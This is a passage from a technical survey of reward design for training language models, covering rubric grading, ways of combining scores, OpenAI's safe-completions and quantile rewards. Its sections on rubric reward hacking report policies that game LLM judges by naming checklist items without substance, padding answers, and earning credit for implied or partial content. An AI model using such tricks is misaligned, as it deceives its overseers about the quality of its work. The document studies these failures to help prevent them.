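Training on a single right-or-wrong check, common in mathematics and programming, amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. Yu and colleagues apply such checks to individual criteria within longer rubrics. A language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The programs can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. About 61% of the criteria in the data for their judge could be checked this way, and the judge scores the rest as 0, 0.5 or 1.

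The extractor is given neither the target nor the image, because it might copy the right value from the target or work out the answer from the image instead of finding it in the response. The rubric writer may not ask the extractor for a judgement in place of a value, for instance by having it report "true" if the response describes a man's hat correctly.

### From verdicts to a reward

For a rubric with weights w_k, the judge returns a vector of verdicts g_k, each 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

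R = [ Σ over w_k > 0 of w_k · g_k + Σ over w_k < 0 of |w_k| · (1 − g_k) ] / Σ |w_k|.

A response thus earns credit for meeting each positive criterion and for avoiding each fault. With weights of 5, 3, 3 and −2, a response that meets all three positive criteria but commits the fault scores 11/13, or 0.85. An empty response scores 2/13 because it avoids the fault.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses another common formula, which adds up the signed weights of the criteria that hold, divides by the total positive weight, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The same two responses then score 9/11 and 0. The choice of formula rarely matters under GRPO, because both formulas are linear functions of the same signed sum before clipping, and normalising within a group of rollouts removes any constant offset or scale. It does matter when clipping takes effect, because a response that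 meets no positive criterion scores 0 whether or not it commits the fault.

The number of judge calls depends on whether the trainer requests verdicts on the criteria separately or together. With 16 rollouts per prompt and 7.5 criteria, separate calls total 120 per prompt, while requesting all the verdicts for a response at once takes 16. Mahmoud and colleagues use a single call per response and found that grading each medical criterion in isolation changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points. Single calls greatly reduce the total when rubrics are long. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses 64 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 300 steps, which makes 153,600 responses to judge. With 27 or more criteria per prompt, separate calls would number over four million.

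### What rubrics added in 2025

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The baselines were a 1-to-10 score with no rubric, a 1-to-10 score with a reference answer for comparison, and a fixed list of four generic criteria.

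Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat the plain 1-to-10 score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret, but brittle. Implicit aggregation returns only one number, so it doesn't provide a reward vector.

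A second experiment, with implicit aggregation throughout, trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| 1-to-10 score | 23.9% |
| 1-to-10 score, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

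A rubric written without the reference improved results about as much as the reference alone, and combining them added roughly another four points. The model's rubrics also performed about as well as the physicians'.

In the main experiment, however, GPT-4o-mini judged both the training rollouts and the HealthBench responses. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would have scored well on both. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, which avoids this problem, and the gain there was smaller.

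### Compensation between criteria

Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion with a weight of 5, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and two minor criteria with weights of 3 each. A response that misses the critical criterion but meets both minor ones scores 6/11. A response that meets only the critical one scores 5/11. If these were the only two rollouts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1 and −1 respectively, and the update would make the response that doesn't mention an ambulance more likely.

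To rule this out, the critical criterion would have to outweigh all the others combined, which is hard to arrange on a list of thirty. The training algorithm adds to the problem because, if no rollout in a group meets the critical criterion, that criterion contributes nothing to the differences in reward within the group, and the policy learns only from the easy criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and rescoring them with the weighted sum. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

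### Does a longer list make gaming harder?

Adding criteria may leave a policy fewer ways to score well without answering well, but this depends on whether the judge applies the criteria correctly and whether the list covers what matters.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the judge by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses on the same criteria. They then took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

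With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was credit that the panel rejected. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The strong judge also led to better HealthBench scores. The medical policy trained with it finished at 31.6%, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and fell to 27.7%.

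The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response had only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* describes a similar failure, in which judges reward empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing.

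A better judge cannot fix a gap in the rubric. The panel of three models compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its base model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the base model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The instructions for the comparison without rubrics somewhat favour short answers, since they tell the judge to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, but a stylistic preference does not easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

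Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics reward. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or the absence of a fault. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. A longer list of things to mention gives the policy more incentive to add text. The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

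*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a larger reversal when it trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. Coverage, the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, the score on separate physician-agreed criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

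The number of criteria does not explain why appropriateness fell in some subjects and rose in others. On a common measure, policies trained on rubrics of 27 to 32 criteria lost 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but gained 16.0 in writing. In science, with 7.5 criteria per prompt, the loss was 11.2. Merely naming a checklist item also earned the most reward in medicine, so how much reward a policy can gain with little effort seems to matter more than the number of criteria.

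### Remedies that change how criteria combine

The same study proposes ProRubric, which sorts a checklist's criteria into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The model that does the grouping also rewrites each group as a short description, which ends by naming a failure that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then returns one verdict per group.

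In the ambulance example, grouping the critical criterion with one of the minor ones gives weights of 8 and 3. A response that meets only the minor criteria then scores 3/11 instead of 6/11, and also meeting the critical criterion would add 8/11 instead of 5/11. But a response that meets only the critical criterion scores zero, so it still ranks below one that meets only the minor criteria. Grouping increases the reward for completing a group but doesn't guarantee that the critical criterion takes priority.

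The experiments on the 4-billion-parameter model separate this change from other explanations.

| Medical training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
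| Weighted sum, with a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped. The KL penalty restored appropriateness mainly by preventing the policy from learning much. Reweighting also failed, perhaps because the change was too small. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, tripling the weights of the critical ones would have given them about 38% of the total positive weight.

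Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Scoring the whole list at once, also without rewording, did slightly better and matched ProRubric, which is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' preference for implicit aggregation. In science, however, it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with ProRubric's 7.5. Adding one criterion, that the response should stay in scope and suit the user, added 8.2 points under the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping. One well-chosen criterion can therefore raise the score when dozens of others do not, although this one describes almost exactly what the test measures.

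None of these policies regained the untrained model's appropriateness. Supervised training on high-scoring responses to rubric prompts gave a higher appropriateness score, 66.3, and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 5 points, while ProRubric raised it by 3. All these appropriateness scores come from one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its agreement with physicians (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect) is slightly below the physicians' agreement with each other (0.65). When the judges had no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's.

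Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The response without the ambulance then scores 0, and the other keeps its 5/11. But strict rules can leave the policy with little to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing group of criteria, the responses within about two-thirds of the GRPO groups received identical rewards, so those groups produced no update. Using products or thresholds instead of averages raises the same difficulty.

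### Remedies that make the judge harder to fool

Yu and colleagues tested their judge on 1,000 responses constructed to deserve little or no credit. On those designed to trick it, the judge gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time. The rate rose to 21.2% without the programmatic checks and to 22.4% when the judge could see the targets and the image. On responses that discussed the problem but gave no final answer, the same changes raised the rate from 11.5% to 15.1% and 15.7%, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed near 95% in every version of the judge, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the difference. Programmatic checks are still only as reliable as the extraction step. On the trick responses, the error rate for checkable criteria was 21.4%, even with the targets hidden.

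The full method also produced better policies than training on final answers alone. A 30-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 73.5 over 15 visual benchmarks reached 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 when trained with the full method on three different training sets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when trained on final answers alone. These comparisons test the rubrics, the hidden information and the zero-reward rule together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

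Other proposals also address unreliable verdicts. *RAR^2* (2026) keeps only the signals that are stable across judgements and distinguish one response from another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has two different models score each response against the whole rubric and gives more weight to the more confident model. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut raises the reward every time. They use the same selection for every rollout of a prompt and leave the judge and the rubric unchanged. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method adds no calls. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, dropping about half the criteria raised the average late-training score, as graded by a stronger judge, from 28.2% to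 30.1% on a hard subset of HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science benchmark. Ignoring 60% slightly hurt performance. A method that puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the rollouts scored 27.0% on the HealthBench subset, below the 28.2% baseline. Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

Dropout mostly slowed a decline. The best medical score at any point in training was 31.2% without it and 31.5% with it, so stopping at the peak would have worked almost as well. The training judge's score can't be used to find that peak, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows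 as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In each of four runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak.

Early stopping would not have prevented the loss of appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. In a repeat of the medical training with regular checkpoints, appropriateness under the weighted sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

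## How is a reward vector turned into one number?

In the ambulance example, a weighted sum let two minor criteria outweigh the critical one. The same can happen with any reward vector. Developers can instead multiply the scores, make one score conditional on another, or use only the lowest. Each rule determines how much a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another.

The three responses about the locked door can show the differences once both scores run from 0 to 1. To rescale them, we halve the helpfulness scores, and add 1 to the harmlessness scores before halving them. The lock-picking lesson becomes A = (1, 0), the general outline B = (0.5, 0.5) and the refusal C = (0, 1). Shifting a scale's zero point adds the same amount to every response's weighted sum, so it doesn't change their ranking by weighted sum, but it can change which response has the highest product.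 On the original scores, the products are −2 for A and 0 for both B and C. On the new scores, B has the highest product, at 0.25. A reward model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, so its raw output is poorly suited to multiplication.

### What each rule trades away

A weighted sum adds up the scores after multiplying each by its weight:

R = w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2.

The weights set how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, compare them to the price per kilo of each mineral that a mine produces. With equal weights, 0.1 more helpfulness always makes up for 0.1 less harmlessness, whether the response was harmless to begin with or already dangerous. A developer who dislikes that trade-off can give safety a larger weight. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026)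 adds up scores for safety, helpfulness and efficiency, subtracts a penalty for refusing innocent requests, and weights the terms so that safety dominates. Its safety score is either 0 or 1, so a large enough weight puts every safe answer above every unsafe one. With a graded safety score, gains in the other scores could still make up for a small enough loss of safety.

The product rule multiplies the scores:

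R = r_1 · r_2.

When the scores are multiplied, a gain in helpfulness counts in proportion to the harmlessness score, and not at all if that score is zero. Doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Multiplying all the scores on one dimension by a constant changes no ranking, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) lists this among the rule's advantages. But A, a dangerous lesson, and C, a useless refusal, both score zero, so the rule ranks them as equally bad.

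A gate lets one score count only if another passes a threshold t. To gate helpfulness on harmlessness:

R = helpfulness if harmlessness ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

No amount of helpfulness can compensate for a harmlessness score below the threshold t. Extra harmlessness above t adds no reward, so the choice of t alone determines how safe a response must be.

The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, R = min(r_1, r_2), so improving anything except the weakest dimension is worth nothing. Tchebycheff scalarization adds weights to this idea. It measures how far each score falls short of the best attainable value z, and counts only the largest weighted shortfall:

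R = −max over i of w_i · (z_i − r_i).

Taking the minimum ranks (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) equally, although the second is plainly better. The version of the Tchebycheff rule in the survey by Roijers and colleagues breaks such ties by also subtracting a very small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls.

The last column below shows what happens if B gets worse on both dimensions.

| Rule | A = (1, 0) | B = (0.5, 0.5) | C = (0, 1) | B lowered to (0.4, 0.4) |
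|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Gate on harmlessness, t = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tchebycheff, weights 0.5 and 0.5, z = (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The weighted sum now ranks B last, while the product, the worst case and the Tchebycheff rule still rank it first. The gate gives all three responses zero because the lowered B falls just below the threshold. With t = 0.3, the gate would have ranked B first. The Tchebycheff result also depends on the weights, since the lowered B ranks first only if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625.

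Most of these rules are cases of the weighted p-norm that *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses to combine rewards, (w_1 · r_1^p + w_2 · r_2^p)^(1/p). This is the weighted sum at p = 1, approaches a product with the weights as exponents as p nears 0, and approaches the worst case as p falls towards minus infinity. With equal weights, the lowered B scores 0.4 at every p, and it scores higher than A and C once p drops below about 0.76. A fairly mild departure from the weighted sum therefore favours the moderate answer.

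### Gated rewards in practice

In most gated rewards the gating score also earns credit of its own. A common form is

R = r_main + w · r_extra if r_main ≥ t, and R = r_main otherwise,

where r_main is often the correctness of an answer and r_extra something like brevity or sound intermediate steps. (ArmoRM's gate is a different device, since it chooses the weights for a prompt.) *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.10 for correct formatting, 0.25 for a right answer and up to about 0.86 for good reasoning steps, but pays for the steps only if the answer is right. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.10, less than any right one. Multiplying by a score that is either 0 or 1 has a similar effect, as in *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which multiplies a judge's safety score by a format check.

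*H²R* (2026) compared gates of different strictness on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With the hard gate, a wrong answer scored 0, and a right one scored 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its reasoning. The trained model solved 45.65% of the test problems, compared with 41.30% under a softer gate and 39.13% with none. The share of wrong answers that received a high reasoning score was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2% respectively. This ordering would be expected if rewarding reasoning teaches the policy to produce plausible steps towards wrong answers. But the accuracies exactly match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the test may have been small and the gap only a few problems.

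A gate can also be gradual. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that traded correctness for side scores when the reward was a plain sum. The fix multiplies the side scores by F · σ(F), where F measures correctness from 0 to 1 and σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a wholly wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. The model can therefore still trade correctness for side scores whenever F is above 0. If the side scores add up to 1, an answer with F = 0.5 earns 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81, which is more than an answer with F = 0.7 and no side credit. Some of the side terms are penalties for cost and redundancy, and the factor removes these too when an answer is wholly wrong.

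*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at Google, calls gating a common reward design. In its definition, extra scores count in full if a response's main score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, no extra score may exceed the main score. When every rollout for a prompt is fully correct, the cap does not apply and the main scores are equal, so the extra scores alone determine which rollouts the update favours. In the paper's experiments with a gated length reward, this hurt performance on mathematics.

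### Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

No choice of weights gives the lowered B the highest score. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A scores w, C scores 1 − w and B scores 0.4, so either A or C always scores at least 0.5. Yet neither A nor C dominates B, so B is on the Pareto front if these are the only three responses. On a graph with one score on each axis, B lies below the straight line from A to C, where the front curves inward.

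The usual objection to weighted sums is that they cannot find solutions in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Shah and Jeewa (2025) restate and test this objection in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, using a game in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may sensibly prefer the mixed site to satisfy different clients, but no set of mineral prices would make it the most profitable choice.

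The objection assumes that the policy must commit to one option. A language model samples its responses, so it can write A half the time and C half the time. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which beat the lowered B on both dimensions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the set of average scores over all stochastic policies is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of average scores with positive weights. The theorem covers all possible policies, though, not just those that training can find.

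A weighted sum still gives little control over which mixture is chosen. In the locked-door example, equal weights make every mixture of A and C equally good, and even slightly unequal weights make either A or C the single best choice. Qiu and colleagues prefer the Tchebycheff rule because it gives each point on the straight edge formed by such mixtures its own weights.

A KL penalty makes the jump less abrupt. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with such a penalty each choice of weights has a single best policy, and that sweeping the weights reaches the whole front, measured in penalised scores. Evenly spaced weights still give unevenly spaced trade-offs. With the original B, beta at 0.1 and a base model that gives all three responses equal probability, increasing the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises mean helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.79, while increasing the weight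 from 0.9 to 1.0 adds less than 0.01. *SURF* corrects for this by estimating how fast the scores change along the front and placing more weights where the scores change quickly.

### Why a mixture can be worse than a moderate answer

A policy that alternates between A and C gives half its users full lock-picking instructions and the other half no help with their door. Its average reward is (0.5, 0.5), but no user gets a response with those scores. Roijers and colleagues raise the same concern about medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment at random may be unethical even if the averages look good.

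The rule that turns a reward vector into one number (the scalarisation) can be applied before or after averaging. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average power use and delay with a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about that one outcome. The company should average first and then apply the rule (scalarised expected returns), while the patient needs the rule applied to each outcome before averaging (expected scalarised returns). The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, as Hayes and colleagues also note, but for other rules it can reverse which option is preferred.

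| Rule and order | Even mixture of A and C | Always B = (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum, either order | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product of the average scores | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Average of the products | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lowest average score | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average of the lowest scores | 0 | 0.4 |

Standard GRPO training scores each rollout separately, so a product or minimum in the reward is applied before averaging, and training favours B. Some methods called "max-min" average first. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) describes one that maximises the lowest expected reward across reward models representing people with different preferences. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that maximising the lowest expected score gives the same optimal value as maximising a weighted sum with the right weights.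 In the locked-door example, those weights are equal and the best policy is an even mixture of A and C, whereas taking the minimum for each response favours B.

Neither averaging across responses first nor scoring each response first suits every dimension. The cost of running a model depends on average response length, so a short answer to one user can offset a long answer to another. But refusing one user does not undo a dangerous answer to someone else, so harmlessness must be judged for each response.

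### OpenAI's safe-completions

The best-documented use of a product of rewards in a deployed model is OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025). Earlier models were trained to either answer or refuse each request, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked a neutrally phrased question about igniting fireworks compositions, but refused a blunter request for the same information. A choice between answering and refusing also works poorly for dual-use subjects, because a general explanation of some biology may be harmless when a detailed protocol is not.

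Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples to consult the safety policy and choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a constructive alternative. In reinforcement learning, two reward models scored the final response. The safety score s was 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation and something in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h also ran from 0 to 1, and the reward was

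r = h · s.

A response could get a high h by helping directly, which meant doing what the user asked, or indirectly, which meant serving the user's wellbeing and underlying goals through safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Without credit for indirect help, every response to a prompt with no safe direct answer would get a product near zero, and the model would have little to learn from. In the locked-door example, crediting the advice to call a locksmith might raise C from (0, 1) to (0.6, 1), which would raise its product from 0 to 0.6, above B's 0.25. How the developer defines the scores can therefore matter as much as the rule that combines them.

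The paper describes the aim as helpfulness within strict safety constraints, but multiplying graded scores still lets greater helpfulness make up for lower safety. A borderline answer with safety s = 0.7 and helpfulness h = 1 gets a reward of 0.7, while a fully compliant answer with s = 1 and h = 0.6 gets only 0.6. A gate requiring s = 1 would rank the compliant answer higher.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two models with a setup like that of its o4-mini. They had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in whether that training used refusals or safe-completions. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, though those two differ in many other ways. Each model produced four completions for each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of which were about illicit activity. A reasoning model labelled each prompt's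 intent, marked each response safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

| User intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | Higher by 9 points |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | Higher by 10 points |

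The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale, which gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice and 3 for a useful alternative. A model trained to add alternatives to its refusals will therefore score higher. In the controlled pair, safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, supported the main result on 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%. They also usually preferred the safe-completion model's answer when asked which response better balanced help and harm.

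Unsafe responses also became less severe, which fits a reward that subtracts more for worse violations. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. A grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to these prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

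The controlled pair is good evidence for the whole method, but it provides little evidence about multiplication in particular, because the fine-tuning examples and the credit for indirect help changed along with the reward. No version used a weighted sum of the same two scores.

### Does the rule change the trained model?

Williams compared combination rules directly, using separate preference models for twelve principles such as toxicity, factuality and sycophancy. The rules included a weighted sum, a minimum, a soft minimum, a median and a product. Under every rule, the policy trained from GPT-2-medium, a very small model even in 2024, beat one trained on a single preference model, and the differences between rules were indistinguishable from noise. Many of the principles were correlated, and a response that does well on most of them will rank high however one combines the scores. The rules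 rank responses differently when a response can gain on one dimension by losing on another, as in the *H²R* experiment, where a wrong answer could still receive credit for its steps.

Weights fitted to human preferences can reproduce flaws in those preferences. In the same experiment, Williams set the weights for the sum by regression on human preferences, and avoiding sycophancy received a negative weight because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answer.

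Developers have since published rewards that treat safety or quality as a condition for other credit. *SafeSearch* (2025), on agents that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative score and grades safe ones by how helpful they are within the policy. An unsafe answer therefore ranks below a useless refusal, a distinction that would be lost if the safety and helpfulness scores were simply multiplied. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for a complete post-training process, lowers an open reward model's score for overlong responses, but only when that score is above zero, which is an arbitrary point on the model's scale.

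## What do samples from the base model tell us before training starts?

Rules for combining scores assume that a number means roughly the same thing on every dimension. Reward models fitted to comparisons don't guarantee this, but we can put the scores on a common scale by ranking each one against the scores of the base model's responses to the same prompt. For example, if a response is more helpful than 90% of the base model's responses and more harmless than 30% of them, we can compare those percentages directly, unlike the raw scores.

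Trainers can precompute reward scores by drawing N responses per training prompt from the base model, scoring each response on every dimension and storing the reward vectors. With 10,000 prompts, 8 responses per prompt and two dimensions, they store 160,000 scores for 80,000 responses. These scores continue to describe the base model throughout training because it stays fixed, while scores from policy rollouts become outdated as updates change the policy.

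Trainers can use the stored vectors to put the dimensions on a common scale, choose or rewrite prompts, and compute weights and baselines.

### Why the best achievable reward is hard to estimate

Samples from the base model are enough to estimate beta · ln E_base[exp(r/beta)], the highest score that any policy can reach on a prompt after the KL penalty, but the number needed can be impractically large. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and beta is 0.1. The average of exp(r/beta) then depends mostly on responses about 10 standard deviations above the mean, which the base model almost never writes. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that a usable estimate would take about e^100 samples per prompt, a number with 44 digits. The number falls quickly as beta grows relative to the spread of the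 scores, but beta values of 0.1 and below are common.

Their method, QRPO, avoids the problem by replacing each reward score with a rank. The constant that was hard to estimate then has an exact formula.

### Ranks as a common scale

The quantile reward of a response y is the share of base-model responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

q(y) = P_base( r(y′) ≤ r(y) ),

where y′ is a fresh response from the base model. To estimate it, the trainer counts how many of the N stored scores are at or below r(y) and divides by N.

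In the locked-door example, the base model gives each response a probability of 1/3. The quantile vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness are A = (1, 1/3), B = (2/3, 2/3) and C = (1/3, 1). Any change that keeps the scores in order, such as multiplying every helpfulness score by ten, would change most weighted sums of the raw scores but none of these quantiles.

If the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the quantile q of a base response has the same uniform distribution on every prompt. A base response has a quantile of at most 0.8 exactly when it is among the lowest-scoring 80% of base responses, which happens 80% of the time. The same is true for every threshold a between 0 and 1, so P(q ≤ a) = a, which defines the uniform distribution.

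The normalising constant Z in the optimal policy is the base model's average of exp(q/beta). For a uniform q this is

Z = ∫ from 0 to 1 of exp(u/beta) du = beta · (exp(1/beta) − 1).

With beta at 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and beta · ln Z is 0.77 on every prompt, whatever the reward model or the subject. The optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(q/beta)/Z, which is 10 for the best response, 3.7 at the 90th percentile and 0.07 at the median. This factor equals 1 at a quantile of 0.77, so the optimal policy makes only the top 23% of base responses more likely. With beta at 0.01, only the top 5% become more likely.

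Knowing Z also simplifies training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses because subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z. With Z known, a single scored response is enough. QRPO adjusts the policy to minimise the squared difference

( q − beta · ln Z − beta · ln(p/p_base) )²,

averaged over the training responses, where p is the policy's probability for the response. Those responses can come from the base model or an existing dataset, so training needs no online sampling.

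The average quantile of a policy's responses is the probability that a response from the policy beats one from the base model on that score. The optimal policy for beta = 0.1 has an average quantile of 0.90. Matrenok and colleagues compare this optimum to drawing 11 responses from the base model and keeping the best.

However, ranks discard the size of the differences between scores. If every response to a question about baking bread is harmless, their harmlessness scores may differ only in the third decimal place, but their quantiles will still spread from 0 to 1. In a weighted sum, these trivial differences count as much as the difference between a safe and a dangerous answer to another prompt. GRPO has the same problem because it divides by the standard deviation.

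### Ties and yes-or-no scores

Many useful scores take only two values, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is labeled safe, or whether it meets one criterion of a rubric. The quantiles of these scores are not uniform, and how ties are treated matters.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability s, and each answer's reward is its quantile, the fraction of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. A correct answer has a quantile of 1 because no answer scores higher. An incorrect answer has a quantile of 1 − s because only incorrect answers score no higher than it does. A correct answer therefore gets only s more reward than an incorrect one, and this difference is smallest on the hardest prompts. InfAlign, an earlier method, counts each tie as half a win, which makes the difference 0.5 on every prompt.

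| Base success rate | Incorrect / correct, ties count fully | Gap | Incorrect / correct, ties count half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.55 | 0.50 |

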